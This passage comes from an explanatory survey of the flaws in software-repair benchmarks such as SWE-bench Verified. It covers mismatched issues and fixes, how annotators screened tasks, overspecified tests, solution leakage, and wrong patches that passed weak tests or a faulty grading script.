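The requirement for a failing test should have removed the 15 refactorings. The developers probably updated the tests to use new names, so the tests failed on the old code, where those names do not exist.

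This reading helps establish that a change fixes a bug, but not that it fixes the bug in a particular report. That hardly mattered for the repair programs of the time, because the tests were their main specification, as Durieux and Abreu explain, and the programs had access to the test results. In SWE-bench the model has to rely on the report, so if the report and the change don't match, the model works on the wrong problem.

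### Misaligned tasks in SWE-bench Verified

Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, looked for such mismatches in all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They examined each report and its discussion, along with the pull request's description, review comments, commits and changed files. A second author reviewed the resulting categories, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 68 misaligned tasks (13.6%), although OpenAI's annotators had already screened the benchmark. The 68 fall into five patterns, and a few tasks fit more than one:

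| Pattern | What goes wrong | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Defective pull request | The fix is incomplete or introduces a new bug | 30 |
| Scope creep | The pull request does more than the report asks | 22 |
| Incomplete specification | Later discussion adds to the report or changes it | 18 |
| Follow-up pull request | An earlier pull request had already done part of the work | 3 |
| Unspecified literal | A test demands exact text that the report does not give | 1 |

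The task sphinx-10614, from the documentation generator Sphinx, is an example of scope creep. The pull request closes three issues, but the model gets the text of only one. A patch that fully resolves that issue may still fail because it doesn't fix the other two. Twelve of the 22 cases are of this kind. In the rest, the developers added a feature or also fixed other problems.

The benchmark's reference fix for sympy-13852 is a pull request that fixed the reported problem but made some tests fail at random. The developers had to correct it later, but the benchmark still uses the original version.

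The report in sympy-20916 describes badly formatted output. A maintainer asked for more detail, and the reporter supplied code with key information in a comment, but the model is not given that comment.

The problem is milder when a pull request follows up on an earlier partial fix. For django-12125, an earlier pull request had partly fixed how Django records the location of a class defined inside another class. The task's pull request fixes the only remaining case, Enum classes (lists of named constants).

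In astropy-13033, the person who reported the bug asked for an error message that tells the user which columns are missing. The test accepts only one exact wording, which the report doesn't specify.

Some mismatches fit none of these patterns. In dvc-4872, a task in the SWE-Gym collection drawn from the data-versioning tool DVC, the pull request accidentally links to issue 4796 but fixes issue 4504. The tests therefore check a different bug from the one described to the model. The two test runs could not have revealed this mistake.

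### Which patterns did human screening remove?

To see how common misalignment is elsewhere, two annotators labelled SWE-Gym, which has 2,438 Python tasks and is widely used for training, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in other languages. They agreed closely on whether a task was misaligned, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. Wang and colleagues report these rates:

| Pattern | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Gym | SWE-bench Multilingual |
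|---|---|---|---|
| Any misalignment | 13.6% | 44.3% | 24.3% |
| Scope creep | 4.4% | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Incomplete specification | 3.6% | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| Unspecified literal | 0.2% | 15.9% | 3.0% |
| Defective pull request | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Follow-up pull request | 0.6% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Others | none | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rate in SWE-bench Verified largely to its human screening. Unspecified literals are almost absent there and scope creep is much rarer, but defective pull requests are about as common as in the other two collections. This makes sense because an annotator who reads a report and its tests can notice a requirement missing from the report, but won't learn that the developers later had to correct the fix.

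The comparison is only suggestive, because the three collections come from different projects. For example, incomplete specifications are much rarer in SWE-bench Verified than in SWE-Gym but only slightly rarer than in SWE-bench Multilingual, so human screening may have done little to reduce them. Labelling the SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI's annotators rejected would be a better test.

### How PAIChecker detects misalignment

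Reading thousands of tasks by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues built PAIChecker, a system of several language-model agents. It reads the text of the report and the pull request first and the code last, because a pull request's description is easier to compare with a report than hundreds of changed lines.

In phase one, three agents work separately:

- The issue analyser compares the report with its discussion. It flags the task if a maintainer had to ask for the code to reproduce the bug, the actual behaviour or the expected behaviour, or if any of these changed during the discussion.
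- The scope analyser flags scope creep if the pull request's text explicitly claims work beyond the report. It also looks for exact text in the tests that the fix introduced and the report lacks.
- The connection analyser searches GitHub for earlier and later pull requests that deal with the same issue.

In phase two, a coordinator checks each label against the evidence and removes unsupported ones. It can also combine odd details from the three agents and assign the label "Others", as PAIChecker did for dvc-4872. Two simpler set-ups with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled that task scope creep even though their reasoning described the pull request as entirely unrelated to the report.

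In phase three, another agent reads the code and removes labels that the code contradicts. For instance, the pull request behind mypy-11632 lists four issues as fixed. The agent found that all four were duplicates with a single cause, so there was no scope creep.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, PAIChecker's verdict on whether a task is misaligned matched the human verdict for 92.1% of SWE-Gym tasks. Always answering "aligned" would score 55.7%, and the best simpler set-up with the same model scored 83.6%. PAIChecker got the exact set of patterns right for 84.7% of tasks. Accuracy fell to 80.6% with Qwen 3.5 Plus. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the best result was 91.7%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 22% of the tasks it flagged as misaligned were aligned.

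False alarms become a bigger share of the flags when fewer tasks are misaligned. On SWE-Gym, the Gemini version caught 91% of the misaligned tasks and wrongly flagged about 7% of the others. With the same error rates on SWE-bench Verified, it would flag

$$0.91 \times 68 + 0.07 \times 432 \approx 62 + 30 = 92$$

tasks, a third of them wrongly. At 8 to 23 cents per task on SWE-Gym, PAIChecker is a cheap way to decide which tasks people should read, but deleting everything it flags would waste many good ones.

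Wang and colleagues also ran PAIChecker on 200 open pull requests from nine active projects. It flagged 78, and they posted comments asking the maintainers to confirm or dispute each finding. The maintainers answered 17 and confirmed 16 of them. This is encouraging, but the other 61 comments got no reply, and the exercise doesn't show how many mismatches PAIChecker missed.

Checking alignment, as PAIChecker does, is also rather different from checking whether a task is clear and well tested. SPICE, another automatic system, does the latter using OpenAI's screening criteria. Of the 644 tasks that both systems examined, SPICE flagged 143, PAIChecker flagged 281, and both flagged 78. About 62 would overlap by chance if the two sets of flags were unrelated, so a task that passes one check may well fail the other.

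### Does a later follow-up make a task unfair?

The largest category, defective pull requests, is also the most debatable. Wang and colleagues argue that the tests may treat buggy behaviour as correct or check only part of a solution. Tests that require the bug unfairly lower scores by rejecting good patches, whereas tests that check only part of a solution raise scores by making the task too easy.

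In 16 of the 30 cases, the reference fix was incomplete. A complete fix should normally pass the tests, and a patch that fixes only what the reference fix did will also pass. In 14 cases, the reference fix introduced a new bug (some tasks may have both problems). A patch without the new bug should pass too, unless the tests depend on that bug. For sympy-13852, it matters whether any of the grading tests are among those that fail at random.

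PAIChecker looks for a later pull request that still addresses the same issue, but finding one doesn't show what the original tests require. A more direct check would be to apply the later pull request on top of the reference fix and rerun the task's tests. If the corrected code fails, the tests require the reference fix's defect and the task is unfair. If it passes, at least one better solution can pass.

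The case against follow-up pull requests is weaker still, because the task is fair as long as the report makes clear what remains to be done. Wang and colleagues object that the model benefits from the earlier work already in the code, but developers nearly always build on earlier work.

Leaving out both categories reduces the 68 misaligned tasks to between 35 and 41, or 7 to 8% of the benchmark. The count is a range because some tasks fit several patterns. Even this may overstate the number of unfair tasks, because scope creep is judged by the pull request's description and changes, and the tests don't always cover the extra work.

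Misaligned tasks are often solvable in practice. Of the 68, 54 have been solved by at least one of the 131 systems on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The other 14 make up 41% of all the tasks that no system has solved, so misalignment is associated with difficulty, but this doesn't show which patterns are responsible. Removing all 68 would change most systems' ranks, usually by a place or two.

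The broad definition makes more sense for training data, because a model trained on a defective fix may learn to write similar ones, whether or not the tests are fair. For a benchmark, it would be more informative to count defective fixes separately from mismatches that cause correct patches to fail.

### One issue, one pull request

Some researchers try to avoid mismatches by accepting only one-to-one pairs of issues and pull requests. For *SIExBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 161 bugs that reveal passwords, private records or other sensitive information. They kept an issue only if exactly one merged pull request resolved it and that pull request resolved no other issue. They also checked each link against GitHub's record of cross-references, to exclude pull requests that only mention an issue.

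This rule would exclude sphinx-10614 because it has three issues. It should also exclude many incomplete fixes and follow-ups, if the developers linked each pull request to the same issue. It can't detect extra work that has no issue of its own, or a report that changed during discussion. It could also miss a case like dvc-4872, since GitHub records accidental and deliberate links the same way.

The rule also excludes some good tasks. The four duplicate reports behind mypy-11632 have one cause and one fix, so any of them might make a fair task. The rule also excludes bugs that took the developers several pull requests to fix, which are probably harder than average. A benchmark built this way may therefore make models look better at repairing code than they are.

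Zhang and colleagues also require every changed file to be source code, including at least one test file and one non-test file. Of 157,730 pairs, 82% failed this requirement. About two-thirds of the rejected pairs changed some other kind of file, such as documentation or configuration, and most of the rest changed no tests. A project that asks for a changelog entry with every fix would lose nearly all its pairs, even if its reports and fixes matched well. The published counts cover only these file requirements, so the number of pairs lost to the one-to-one rule is unknown.

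## How do annotators judge whether a fix can be worked out from the report?

A task can be unfair even when its pull request fixes exactly the reported bug, because the tests may check something the report leaves open. Benchmark builders therefore ask developers to judge whether a competent developer could have filled the gap. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, and several later benchmarks reuse its annotation questions.

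### How OpenAI screened SWE-bench

For the 2024 screening, OpenAI had 93 software developers experienced in Python review 1,699 tasks, a random sample of SWE-bench's 2,294. Three developers labelled each task separately, making 5,097 reviews in total, or about 55 per developer.

OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks with particular care and used them as a test that every annotator had to pass. Annotators got detailed feedback along the way. They did not need to know the twelve projects beforehand, but they had time to explore each codebase they worked on.

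The procedure is in OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*. An annotator first opens the pull request and gets to know the fix and the code around it. They then read the report as if they were an experienced engineer who has to resolve it with the whole codebase at hand but nobody to ask. They must not follow links or read the comments under the issue, since the model sees neither. After that they study the reference fix and the tests, and judge whether all reasonable solutions would pass. Each judgement gets a label from 0 to 3:

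| Label | The report | The tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Well specified, with a clear idea of what a fix must do | Cover all possible solutions |
| 1 | Has some blanks, but there is a sensible reading | Cover most correct solutions, but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, so it is unclear what a successful fix would look like | Work, but may miss some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or look for something other than the issue |

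Annotators explained both labels in writing, estimated how long the fix would take, and reported any other major problem. Labels 2 and 3 counted as severe. OpenAI used the most severe of the three annotators' labels on each scale, so a single annotator could get a task removed.

The scale for tests mostly measures whether they are overspecified. Annotators could report a weak test as too broad or as another major problem, but they didn't have to look for wrong patches that would pass. A task's inclusion in SWE-bench Verified is therefore poor evidence that its tests reject wrong patches.

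### A bad task: scikit-learn-14520

OpenAI's example of a bad task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The library's `TfidfVectorizer` turns documents into numbers, and one of its methods accepts a setting called `copy`. The reporter noticed that the method ignores this setting and always uses `copy=False`. They linked to the two relevant lines of code and asked whether they were missing something.

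The reporter's observation is easy to confirm in the code, but the right response is unclear. The developers could make the setting work, delete it, or keep it for compatibility with old programs and warn people that it does nothing. They might also have intended the current behaviour. This report is the model example of a label of 2 in the annotation instructions.

The scikit-learn developers chose the warning. The test calls the method with `copy=True` and passes only if the code raises a DeprecationWarning with a particular message, that the setting is unused, deprecated since version 0.22 and unsupported from version 0.24. The developers settled on this wording in the pull request discussion, which the model can't see. The tests get a 3, and OpenAI calls the task nearly impossible.

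Both the report and the test in this task need repair. If only the test were changed, to accept any deprecation warning, a model that made the setting work instead would still fail. If only the report were changed, to ask for a deprecation warning, a model that worded the warning differently would still fail.

### Why OpenAI removed two-thirds of the tasks

At least one annotator gave the report a severe label in 38.3% of tasks, and at least one gave the tests a severe label in 61.1%. Because of these labels and the other major problems, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample, which left roughly 540 tasks. To make a set of 500, it kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take over an hour to fix and picked the rest at random.

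The two kinds of flag overlap heavily. Annotators flagged 38.3% of tasks for a severely unclear report and 61.1% for unfair tests, and at least 31% of all tasks must have had both flags. The overlap makes sense because the less a report specifies, the more the tests depend on details found only in the reference fix. But 30% of the tasks were removed even though no annotator had found the report severely unclear, so a clear report does not guarantee a fair task.

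The 68.3% figure probably overstates the share of SWE-bench tasks that are bad, because OpenAI's filtering, which it calls "likely to be overzealous", also removes good tasks. OpenAI accepts that loss to be more confident in the remaining tasks, on which GPT-4o scored twice as high as on the original benchmark. The number of good tasks removed depends on how often annotators make mistakes.

Suppose that each annotator wrongly flags a share $a$ of the good tasks and overlooks a share $b$ of the bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough to remove a task, then

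$$\text{good tasks removed} = 1-(1-a)^3, \qquad \text{bad tasks kept} = b^3.$$

With $a = 10\%$ and $b = 40\%$, which are made-up values, the possible rules compare like this:

| A task goes if | Good tasks removed | Bad tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| The only annotator flags it | 10% | 40% |
| Any of three flags it | 27% | 6% |
| At least two of three flag it | 3% | 35% |
| All three flag it | 0.1% | 78% |

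OpenAI's rule is sensible if good tasks are plentiful and a bad one does a lot of harm, but it still leaves some bad tasks in the benchmark. For these error rates to result in the removal of 68.3% of tasks, about 62% of the original tasks would have to be bad. With so many bad tasks at the start, the 6.4% of them that the rule missed would make up one in eight of the tasks that remained.

### Why annotators make the same mistakes

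The calculation is also too optimistic, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the bad tasks have an obvious flaw, which each annotator overlooks 10% of the time, and the other half have a subtle one, which each overlooks 70% of the time. The average is still 40%, but the share of bad tasks that all three annotators overlook rises from 6% to 17%.

OpenAI published its labels, so other researchers can look for shared mistakes. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) starts from the tasks on which all three annotators agreed about whether there was a severe problem. Combined with OpenAI's percentages, its counts give roughly this picture:

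| Severe label from | Nobody | One or two annotators | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 1,049 | 589 | 61 |
| Tests | 660 | 718 | 321 |

Of the 650 reports with at least one severe label, only 61 got one from every annotator. Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of this disagreement. For *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two researchers marked what kinds of information each of the 500 reports in SWE-bench Verified contains, which is a simpler question than whether the information is enough to work out a fix. Their median Cohen's kappa was still only 0.57.

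Still, the labels are much better than random. If annotators had flagged tasks at random, at rates that left the same number of tasks unflagged, all three would have agreed on a severe label for about 6 reports and 33 sets of tests. They actually agreed on about ten times as many.

However, annotators can agree on a wrong label. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two of the researchers reread the unanimous labels and discarded 34 for reports and 148 for tests. In the reports, key information was behind a link. The tests mostly checked for an exact error message that the report did not give, yet all three annotators had accepted them. If each annotator independently missed 40% of such flaws, there would have to be about 2,300 flawed tasks for all three to miss 148, which is more than anyone reviewed. Annotators either miss this flaw much more often than that or tend to miss it in the same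 tasks.

The study's two printed examples are less clear-cut than its total suggests. In one, a Matplotlib user asks about puzzling values in a screenshot. The researchers count the image as an external link that the model can't open, so they call the report underspecified. But OpenAI had told its annotators to assume that images in the report would be visible. Everyone who followed that instruction would accept the task, so hiring more annotators would not have helped.

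In the other example, a test for Django expects the exact message that the argument `bar` has an "invalid int value". The report doesn't contain this text, but it explains that Django builds its command parser on Python's standard `argparse` module and fails to pass the parser's error settings on to its subcommands. Since `argparse` writes the message, a developer who passes the settings on gets the expected text. The three annotators were probably right, so 148 is likely to overstate their mistakes.

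The procedure itself also causes shared mistakes. All three annotators read the pull request before the report, and a report tends to look clearer to someone who already knows the answer. They had the same instructions and passed the same entrance test, and often none of them knew the project well. OpenAI also didn't ask them to write a different fix and run the tests on it, which would have immediately exposed many overspecified tests.

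### The second audit, in 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

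They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require particular details of the implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check functions that the report does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

Both narrow and wide tests are overspecified. Pylint-4551 is OpenAI's example of a narrow test. Pylint checks Python code and comes with a tool, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The reporter wanted pyreverse to show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The developers' solution added a function, `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A patch without a function of that name fails even if it makes pyreverse draw the correct diagrams, because the test file stops with an ImportError before it checks anything.

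Sympy-18199 has a wide test. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers $x$ such that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. According to the report, it misses the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$, as in

$$x^5 \equiv 17 \times 17 \pmod{17}.$$

Adding the missing solution fixes the reported problem. But the pull request closes three issues, and the tests cover all of them. One of the other changes makes the function work when $p$ is not a prime number. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues, much as in the Sphinx task that Wang and colleagues identified.

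The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and flawed tasks are bound to be more common among those. If the 362 tasks outside that group were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. That figure is a minimum only if the reviewers were right about all 82. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible, and attributes this to memorised fixes.

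An earlier outside check, Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), found a lower share of invalid tasks than OpenAI did. Brand and Denain looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 of them (35%) invalid and estimated that 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. Their sample should have had a higher share of invalid tasks than OpenAI's 138, some of which o3 solved part of the time, but OpenAI rejected 59.4%. The difference probably comes from how the reviewers judged the tasks and how thoroughly they looked, though Brand and Denain describe their own standard as very strict.

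### Why did the first screening miss these tasks?

The annotators' failure to reject pylint-4551 is hard to excuse, because OpenAI warned them in its 2024 instructions about tests that use a new function name from the reference fix, and called this one of the most common problems. All three must have given the tests a 0 or a 1, since one severe label would have removed the task. The name appears in an import line, which a reader who concentrates on what the tests check can easily skip.

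SWE-bench's automatic filter for ImportErrors should have caught the task even earlier, because `get_annotation` did not exist in the old code. OpenAI doesn't explain how the task passed the filter.

The flaw in sympy-18199 is harder to spot because all the tests are for the function named in the report. The additional tests therefore look like thorough testing of the same fix. An annotator has to compare each test with the report and know enough mathematics to see which ones check something the report doesn't cover. The pull request's description lists three issues, but an annotator who reads it first may come to think all three are part of the task.

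The reviewers in 2026 also had evidence from stronger models. When a strong model repeatedly fails a task with patches that look correct, there is good reason to suspect the tests. Reviewers in 2024 didn't have this evidence, because the best system solved 20% of SWE-bench and a failure usually meant that the model was not good enough.

Doubling the number of reviewers to six also helps, but it makes false alarms more common. With the same made-up error rates, only 0.4% of bad tasks would get past all six independent reviewers, but 47% of good tasks would be wrongly flagged by at least one. So the second team, which checked each reported problem, was essential.

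This kind of audit starts from tasks that models fail, so it won't find tasks that models pass only because the tests are weak, or tasks with unfair tests that a model passes from memory.

### What may a developer use besides the report?

Equally careful annotators can disagree about what a developer should be able to work out, and OpenAI's instructions are not entirely consistent on this. Annotators imagine having the whole codebase when they judge the report, but when they judge the tests, they have to check that the tests don't rely on details missing from the report. If the report leaves out a detail that the code makes clear, the report can get a 0 and the tests a 3. This may explain some of the gap between 38.3% and 61.1%.

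The narrowest standard is to accept only what the report says. Reviewers can apply it quickly and fairly consistently. But it rejects fair tasks such as the Django one, where the code produces the expected error message. It also rejects tasks that require only normal engineering. Brand and Denain rejected one because the report is about negative hours and the tests also check negative minutes. Most developers who fixed the hours would surely check the minutes as well.

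Under a broader standard, a fix can also depend on conventions that a developer can pick up from the project's existing code. Brand and Denain write that this standard would bring their estimate of bad tasks in the benchmark closer to 5% than 10%, so the choice of standard could change the estimate by a factor of two.

The dispute over django-15869 is about whether a project's conventions can make a test fair. The report asks the developers to deprecate `length_is`, a filter for web page templates, in favour of another filter, `length`. The tests check the exact text of the deprecation warning, and the original annotators considered them unfair. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* gave the task to two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which found other tests in Django that check deprecation warnings word for word and concluded that these were fair too. The paper argues that a convention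 shows how the developers write tests, not whether the tests accept every valid solution.

They are right about this task, but the objection is too general. A test's fairness depends on whether the convention leads to one answer. A developer can learn from Django's code that a deprecated feature should raise a warning, and probably which type of warning to use, but not the exact wording that someone will choose for this particular filter. A test that checked only the type of warning would have been fair, whether or not the report mentioned it.

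Another possible standard uses the comments on the issue as evidence. Wang and colleagues, for example, count a maintainer's request for missing details as a sign that the report is incomplete. The advantage is that the maintainer asked before anyone had written the fix, so hindsight could not influence the request. This standard also revealed gaps that OpenAI's annotators had missed.

However, a request for more detail doesn't always mean that the detail was necessary. Many busy maintainers routinely ask for a short example even when they could find the cause themselves. The lack of a request is also weak evidence that the report was sufficient, because a maintainer who knows the project and has the authority to decide how it should behave may not need to ask a question that would stop an outsider.

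OpenAI's annotators could not use this evidence because they weren't allowed to read the comments. The rule was sensible because the comments might have filled gaps that the model would still face. A simple improvement would be to have annotators label the report first and then read the comments, after which they could make the label more severe but not less. They could also read the pull request after labelling the report instead of before.

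### The same questions with different rules

Other benchmarks have used OpenAI's questions and lost far fewer tasks. Zan and colleagues had ten Java developers answer them and removed 34% of their tasks. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from the company ByteDance, covers seven languages including Java, Go and C++. Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *MobileDev-Bench*, screened tasks from 19 mobile apps. These are the removal rates, with severe labels as a share of all the tasks screened:

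| Tasks | How annotators reach a verdict | Report severely unclear | Tests severely unfair | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,699 from SWE-bench | Three work alone, and the most severe label decides | 38.3% | 61.1% | 68.3% |
| 2,456 in seven languages | Two work alone, then settle on one label | 5.0% | 27.0% | 33.6% |
| 541 from mobile apps | Two work alone, then discuss disagreements | 15.5% | 18.3% | 24.8% |

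The number of annotators and the way their labels are combined explain much of the difference in this table, so the table doesn't show that Python projects have worse reports. The published labels for SWE-bench imply that an average annotator flagged between 15 and 27% of the reports and between 33 and 47% of the tests. The low end of the range for reports matches the result for mobile apps. Combining the same annotators' labels with OpenAI's rule raises these figures to 38.3% of the reports and 61.1% of the tests.

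Discussion between two annotators removes careless flags, but it can also remove correct ones if the annotator who noticed the problem gives in. Fakorede and colleagues don't publish the labels from before the discussion, so readers can't tell how often either happened.

The accuracy of the labels also depends on the annotators. ByteDance hired 68 annotators through outsourcing, asked for at least two years' experience in the relevant programming language, and gave them an hour of training. A team of 14 engineers wrote reference answers and required the labels for each language to be at least 80% accurate.

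The results also vary a lot by language. Leaving aside tasks with other serious problems, annotators rejected the tests in 39% of the JavaScript tasks but only 10% of the Java tasks. JavaScript developers may write narrower tests, or the people who labelled JavaScript may have been stricter. Since different people labelled each language, the figures can't separate the two. (Anyone who compares the raw labels should also know that *Multi-SWE-bench* turned OpenAI's scale around, so that 3 is the best score.)

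A direct comparison would need several teams to label the same tasks. Without that, a removal rate mainly reflects the procedure used, and a benchmark that had 25% of its tasks removed may contain more bad tasks than one that had 68% removed.

### What if there is no report?

*SWE-sweep* gives an agent a codebase with many known bugs, but no report, and asks it to find and fix as many as it can. This requires a definition of what a developer can work out from the code alone. A bug counts only if the code and documentation make clear what should happen, or if the failure is bad under any circumstances, such as a crash or the loss of a user's data.

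One bug that qualifies is in NumPy, a library for numerical computing. Its documentation defines the variance of a list of numbers as the average of

$$|x - \bar{x}|^2,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean. For some complex numbers, the code left out the absolute value and returned the wrong result. Anyone who compares the code with the formula can see the mistake. A change to Gson, a Java library, did not qualify. It made the library accept a number written as text, and nothing in the documentation promises that.

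The tests have to meet a similar standard. They can require an exact error message only if the existing code or documentation determines it. The tests for pylint-4551 and scikit-learn-14520 would not meet this standard. In one rejected task, the tests require the version number "2.18.1" to be reduced to 2 and 18, although keeping all three parts would be just as correct. But a NumPy test that expects a certain type of error when a function tries to change read-only data is acceptable, because a closely related function already raises that error.

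Three language models applied these criteria, and a bug was kept only if all three accepted it. The requirement that the bug be recognisable from the code removed 40% of the candidates. Four of the researchers then reviewed 50 of the accepted bugs. At least three of the four accepted 47 at first, and 49 after reading the models' reasons. But the reviewers saw the original report, the fix and the tests, so they had the same benefit of hindsight as OpenAI's annotators.

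The researchers also tested how much a model can do with different amounts of information. These are the results of the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 684 bugs from 20 projects:

| What the agent gets | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Only the code | 4.8% |
| The lines that the reference fixes changed | 19.2% |
| The same lines, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% |
| The original reports | 75.3% |
| The reports and the lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% |

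The 4.8% is weak evidence of whether the fixes are recoverable, because an agent that has to search a whole codebase will overlook most of the bugs. The two settings with a separate run for each bug are more useful. An agent that knew where the bug was, but not what was wrong, fixed 39.2%, and it fixed 87.3% when it also had the report. Unless the model remembered some of the fixes, this means that for at least 87.3% of these bugs, someone who hasn't seen the tests can write a patch that passes them. Annotators who only read tasks can't provide that kind of evidence.

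The reports therefore made a difference of 48 points for bugs that reviewers considered recognisable without them. Part of this may be because a report saves the agent work. But a reviewer who has seen the fix can find a sentence in the documentation that shows the behaviour is a bug, while an agent or developer who hasn't seen the fix must first realise that the sentence matters.

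## When does a passing patch not show that the model worked out the fix?

A passing patch, like those behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 87.3% score, doesn't always show that the model worked out the fix. The bug report may already contain the fix, weak tests may accept a wrong patch, or the model may have seen the fix during training.

### Reports that contain the fix

Researchers use the term "solution leakage" for cases where the text given to the model already contains all or much of the fix. An example is the task django-11099, which OpenAI discusses in its 2026 post. Django checked usernames against a pattern ending in `$`, which also accepts a name followed by a line break. The report suggests ending the pattern with `\Z` instead, and the reference fix makes that change in two places.

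In SWE-Bench+, an early study from 2024, Aleithan and colleagues read 251 passing patches from a single system, SWE-agent running GPT-4. According to a summary in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), the issue description gave away the complete solution for 82 of the patches (32.67%). Another 12.75% were wrong but passed anyway.

The summary slightly misreports the 32.67% figure, because Aleithan and colleagues also counted solutions posted in the comments. Prompts don't normally include the comments, so 32.67% is an upper limit on how often the report's text could have given the model the answer. A comment can still help if an evaluation includes the discussion in the prompt, or if the page was in the model's training data, but the second case is contamination and needs different evidence.

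A fix leaked in the opening post is a problem for a benchmark meant to measure diagnosis, but it doesn't make the task invalid. Real users often suggest fixes, and a developer still has to find the code and check that the suggestion is right. django-11099 is an excellent task if the standard is whether the fix can be worked out from the report, but a passing patch is little evidence that the model could have found the cause by itself. Benchmark builders could search each opening post for the lines that the reference fix adds, and report scores separately for the tasks where they appear.

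### Finding wrong patches that pass

CodeStory's SymPy patch silenced an error message even for points with imaginary coordinates. It passed because no test included such a point. Three research groups have looked for cases like this systematically. Each searches for an input on which a passing patch and the reference fix behave differently, and must then decide whether the difference is an error.

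*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examines 877 passing patches that three systems (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The researchers first ran all of a project's tests instead of only the test files that the pull request had changed. They rejected a patch if it failed a test that the reference fix passed. They reran those tests 20 times with the reference fix to rule out random failures, and they ignored tests of formatting rules. This caught 68 wrong patches (7.8%). CodeStory's patch for django-13279, for example, added code to store session data in an older format but failed an existing test of the function that reads that format.

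They then used a tool of their own, PatchDiff, to write new tests:

1. PatchDiff runs the existing tests and records which functions they call on the way to the changed code. It selects up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly.
2. For each function, it gives GPT-4o mini both patches, the surrounding code and examples of the calls. The model writes ten test files that should pass with one patch and fail with the other, and gets two chances to repair tests that don't work.
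3. PatchDiff discards tests that check anything other than the selected functions. It runs the rest 20 times with each patch, and keeps a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

For the SymPy task, sympy-22714, PatchDiff wrote the missing test, which creates a point with an imaginary coordinate while automatic evaluation is off.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference doesn't necessarily make a patch wrong, so the researchers checked 77 of the 260 by reading the report, both patches and the test results for each. They called a patch correct if it did what the report asked without breaking anything else. By this standard, 22 were wrong and 4 were correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the reports don't say which behaviour is right.

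One undecided patch is for matplotlib-25311, in which saving a figure to a file crashes because the figure's canvas can't be saved. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out of the file and sets it to nothing when the figure is loaded. The reference fix keeps the canvas available after loading. The reporter asks only for the crash to stop, so either fix could be acceptable.

If the 77 are typical, the share of passing patches that are certainly wrong is about

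$$\frac{\frac{22}{77} \times 260 + 23}{877} \approx 11\%,$$

where 23 is the number of wrong patches that the full test suites caught and PatchDiff missed. This inflates the three systems' resolve rates by a little over 6 points on average. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be 31%. Most of the uncertainty about weak tests therefore comes from underspecified reports, and better tests can't remove it.

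### UTBoost and the misread logs

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write extra tests from the report and the original tests. The model picks the three test files most likely to need additions, then the functions or classes within them, and then the lines. It writes dozens of candidate tests for each task, and UTBoost runs them on the reference fix and the passing patches. When the results differ, two of the researchers review the tests and patches and agree on whether the original tests were too weak.

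In their example, seaborn-3010, a passing patch is clearly wrong. The reporter asked for the curve-fitting function in Seaborn, a statistical charting library, to handle missing data. The original test removes values from both `x` and `y`. A patch from IBM's SWE-1.0 drops the missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then have different lengths. It passes the original test but fails when only `x` has missing values, which is an ordinary case of what the reporter asked for.

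UTBoost found weak tests in 26 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. It also found weak tests in 23 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 mostly simpler bug fixes, where 170 of 599 patches were wrong.

Some wrong patches had passed because SWE-bench's grading script misread the test logs. The script reads each test's name and result from a log, and it sometimes made mistakes when the log spread one test over two lines. In django-13710, it recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Yu and colleagues repaired the script, which changed the lists of grading tests for 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and exposed 79 wrong patches there. Only two of these were among the 92 that the new tests had caught, so almost half of the wrong patches they found in SWE-bench Verified had passed because of the script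 rather than weak tests. The often-quoted total of 345 wrong patches combines both causes and both benchmarks.

### SWE-ABS and deliberately wrong fixes

UTBoost generates tests without first identifying the mistakes they should catch. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same first author, adds that step by having a model make mistakes on purpose.

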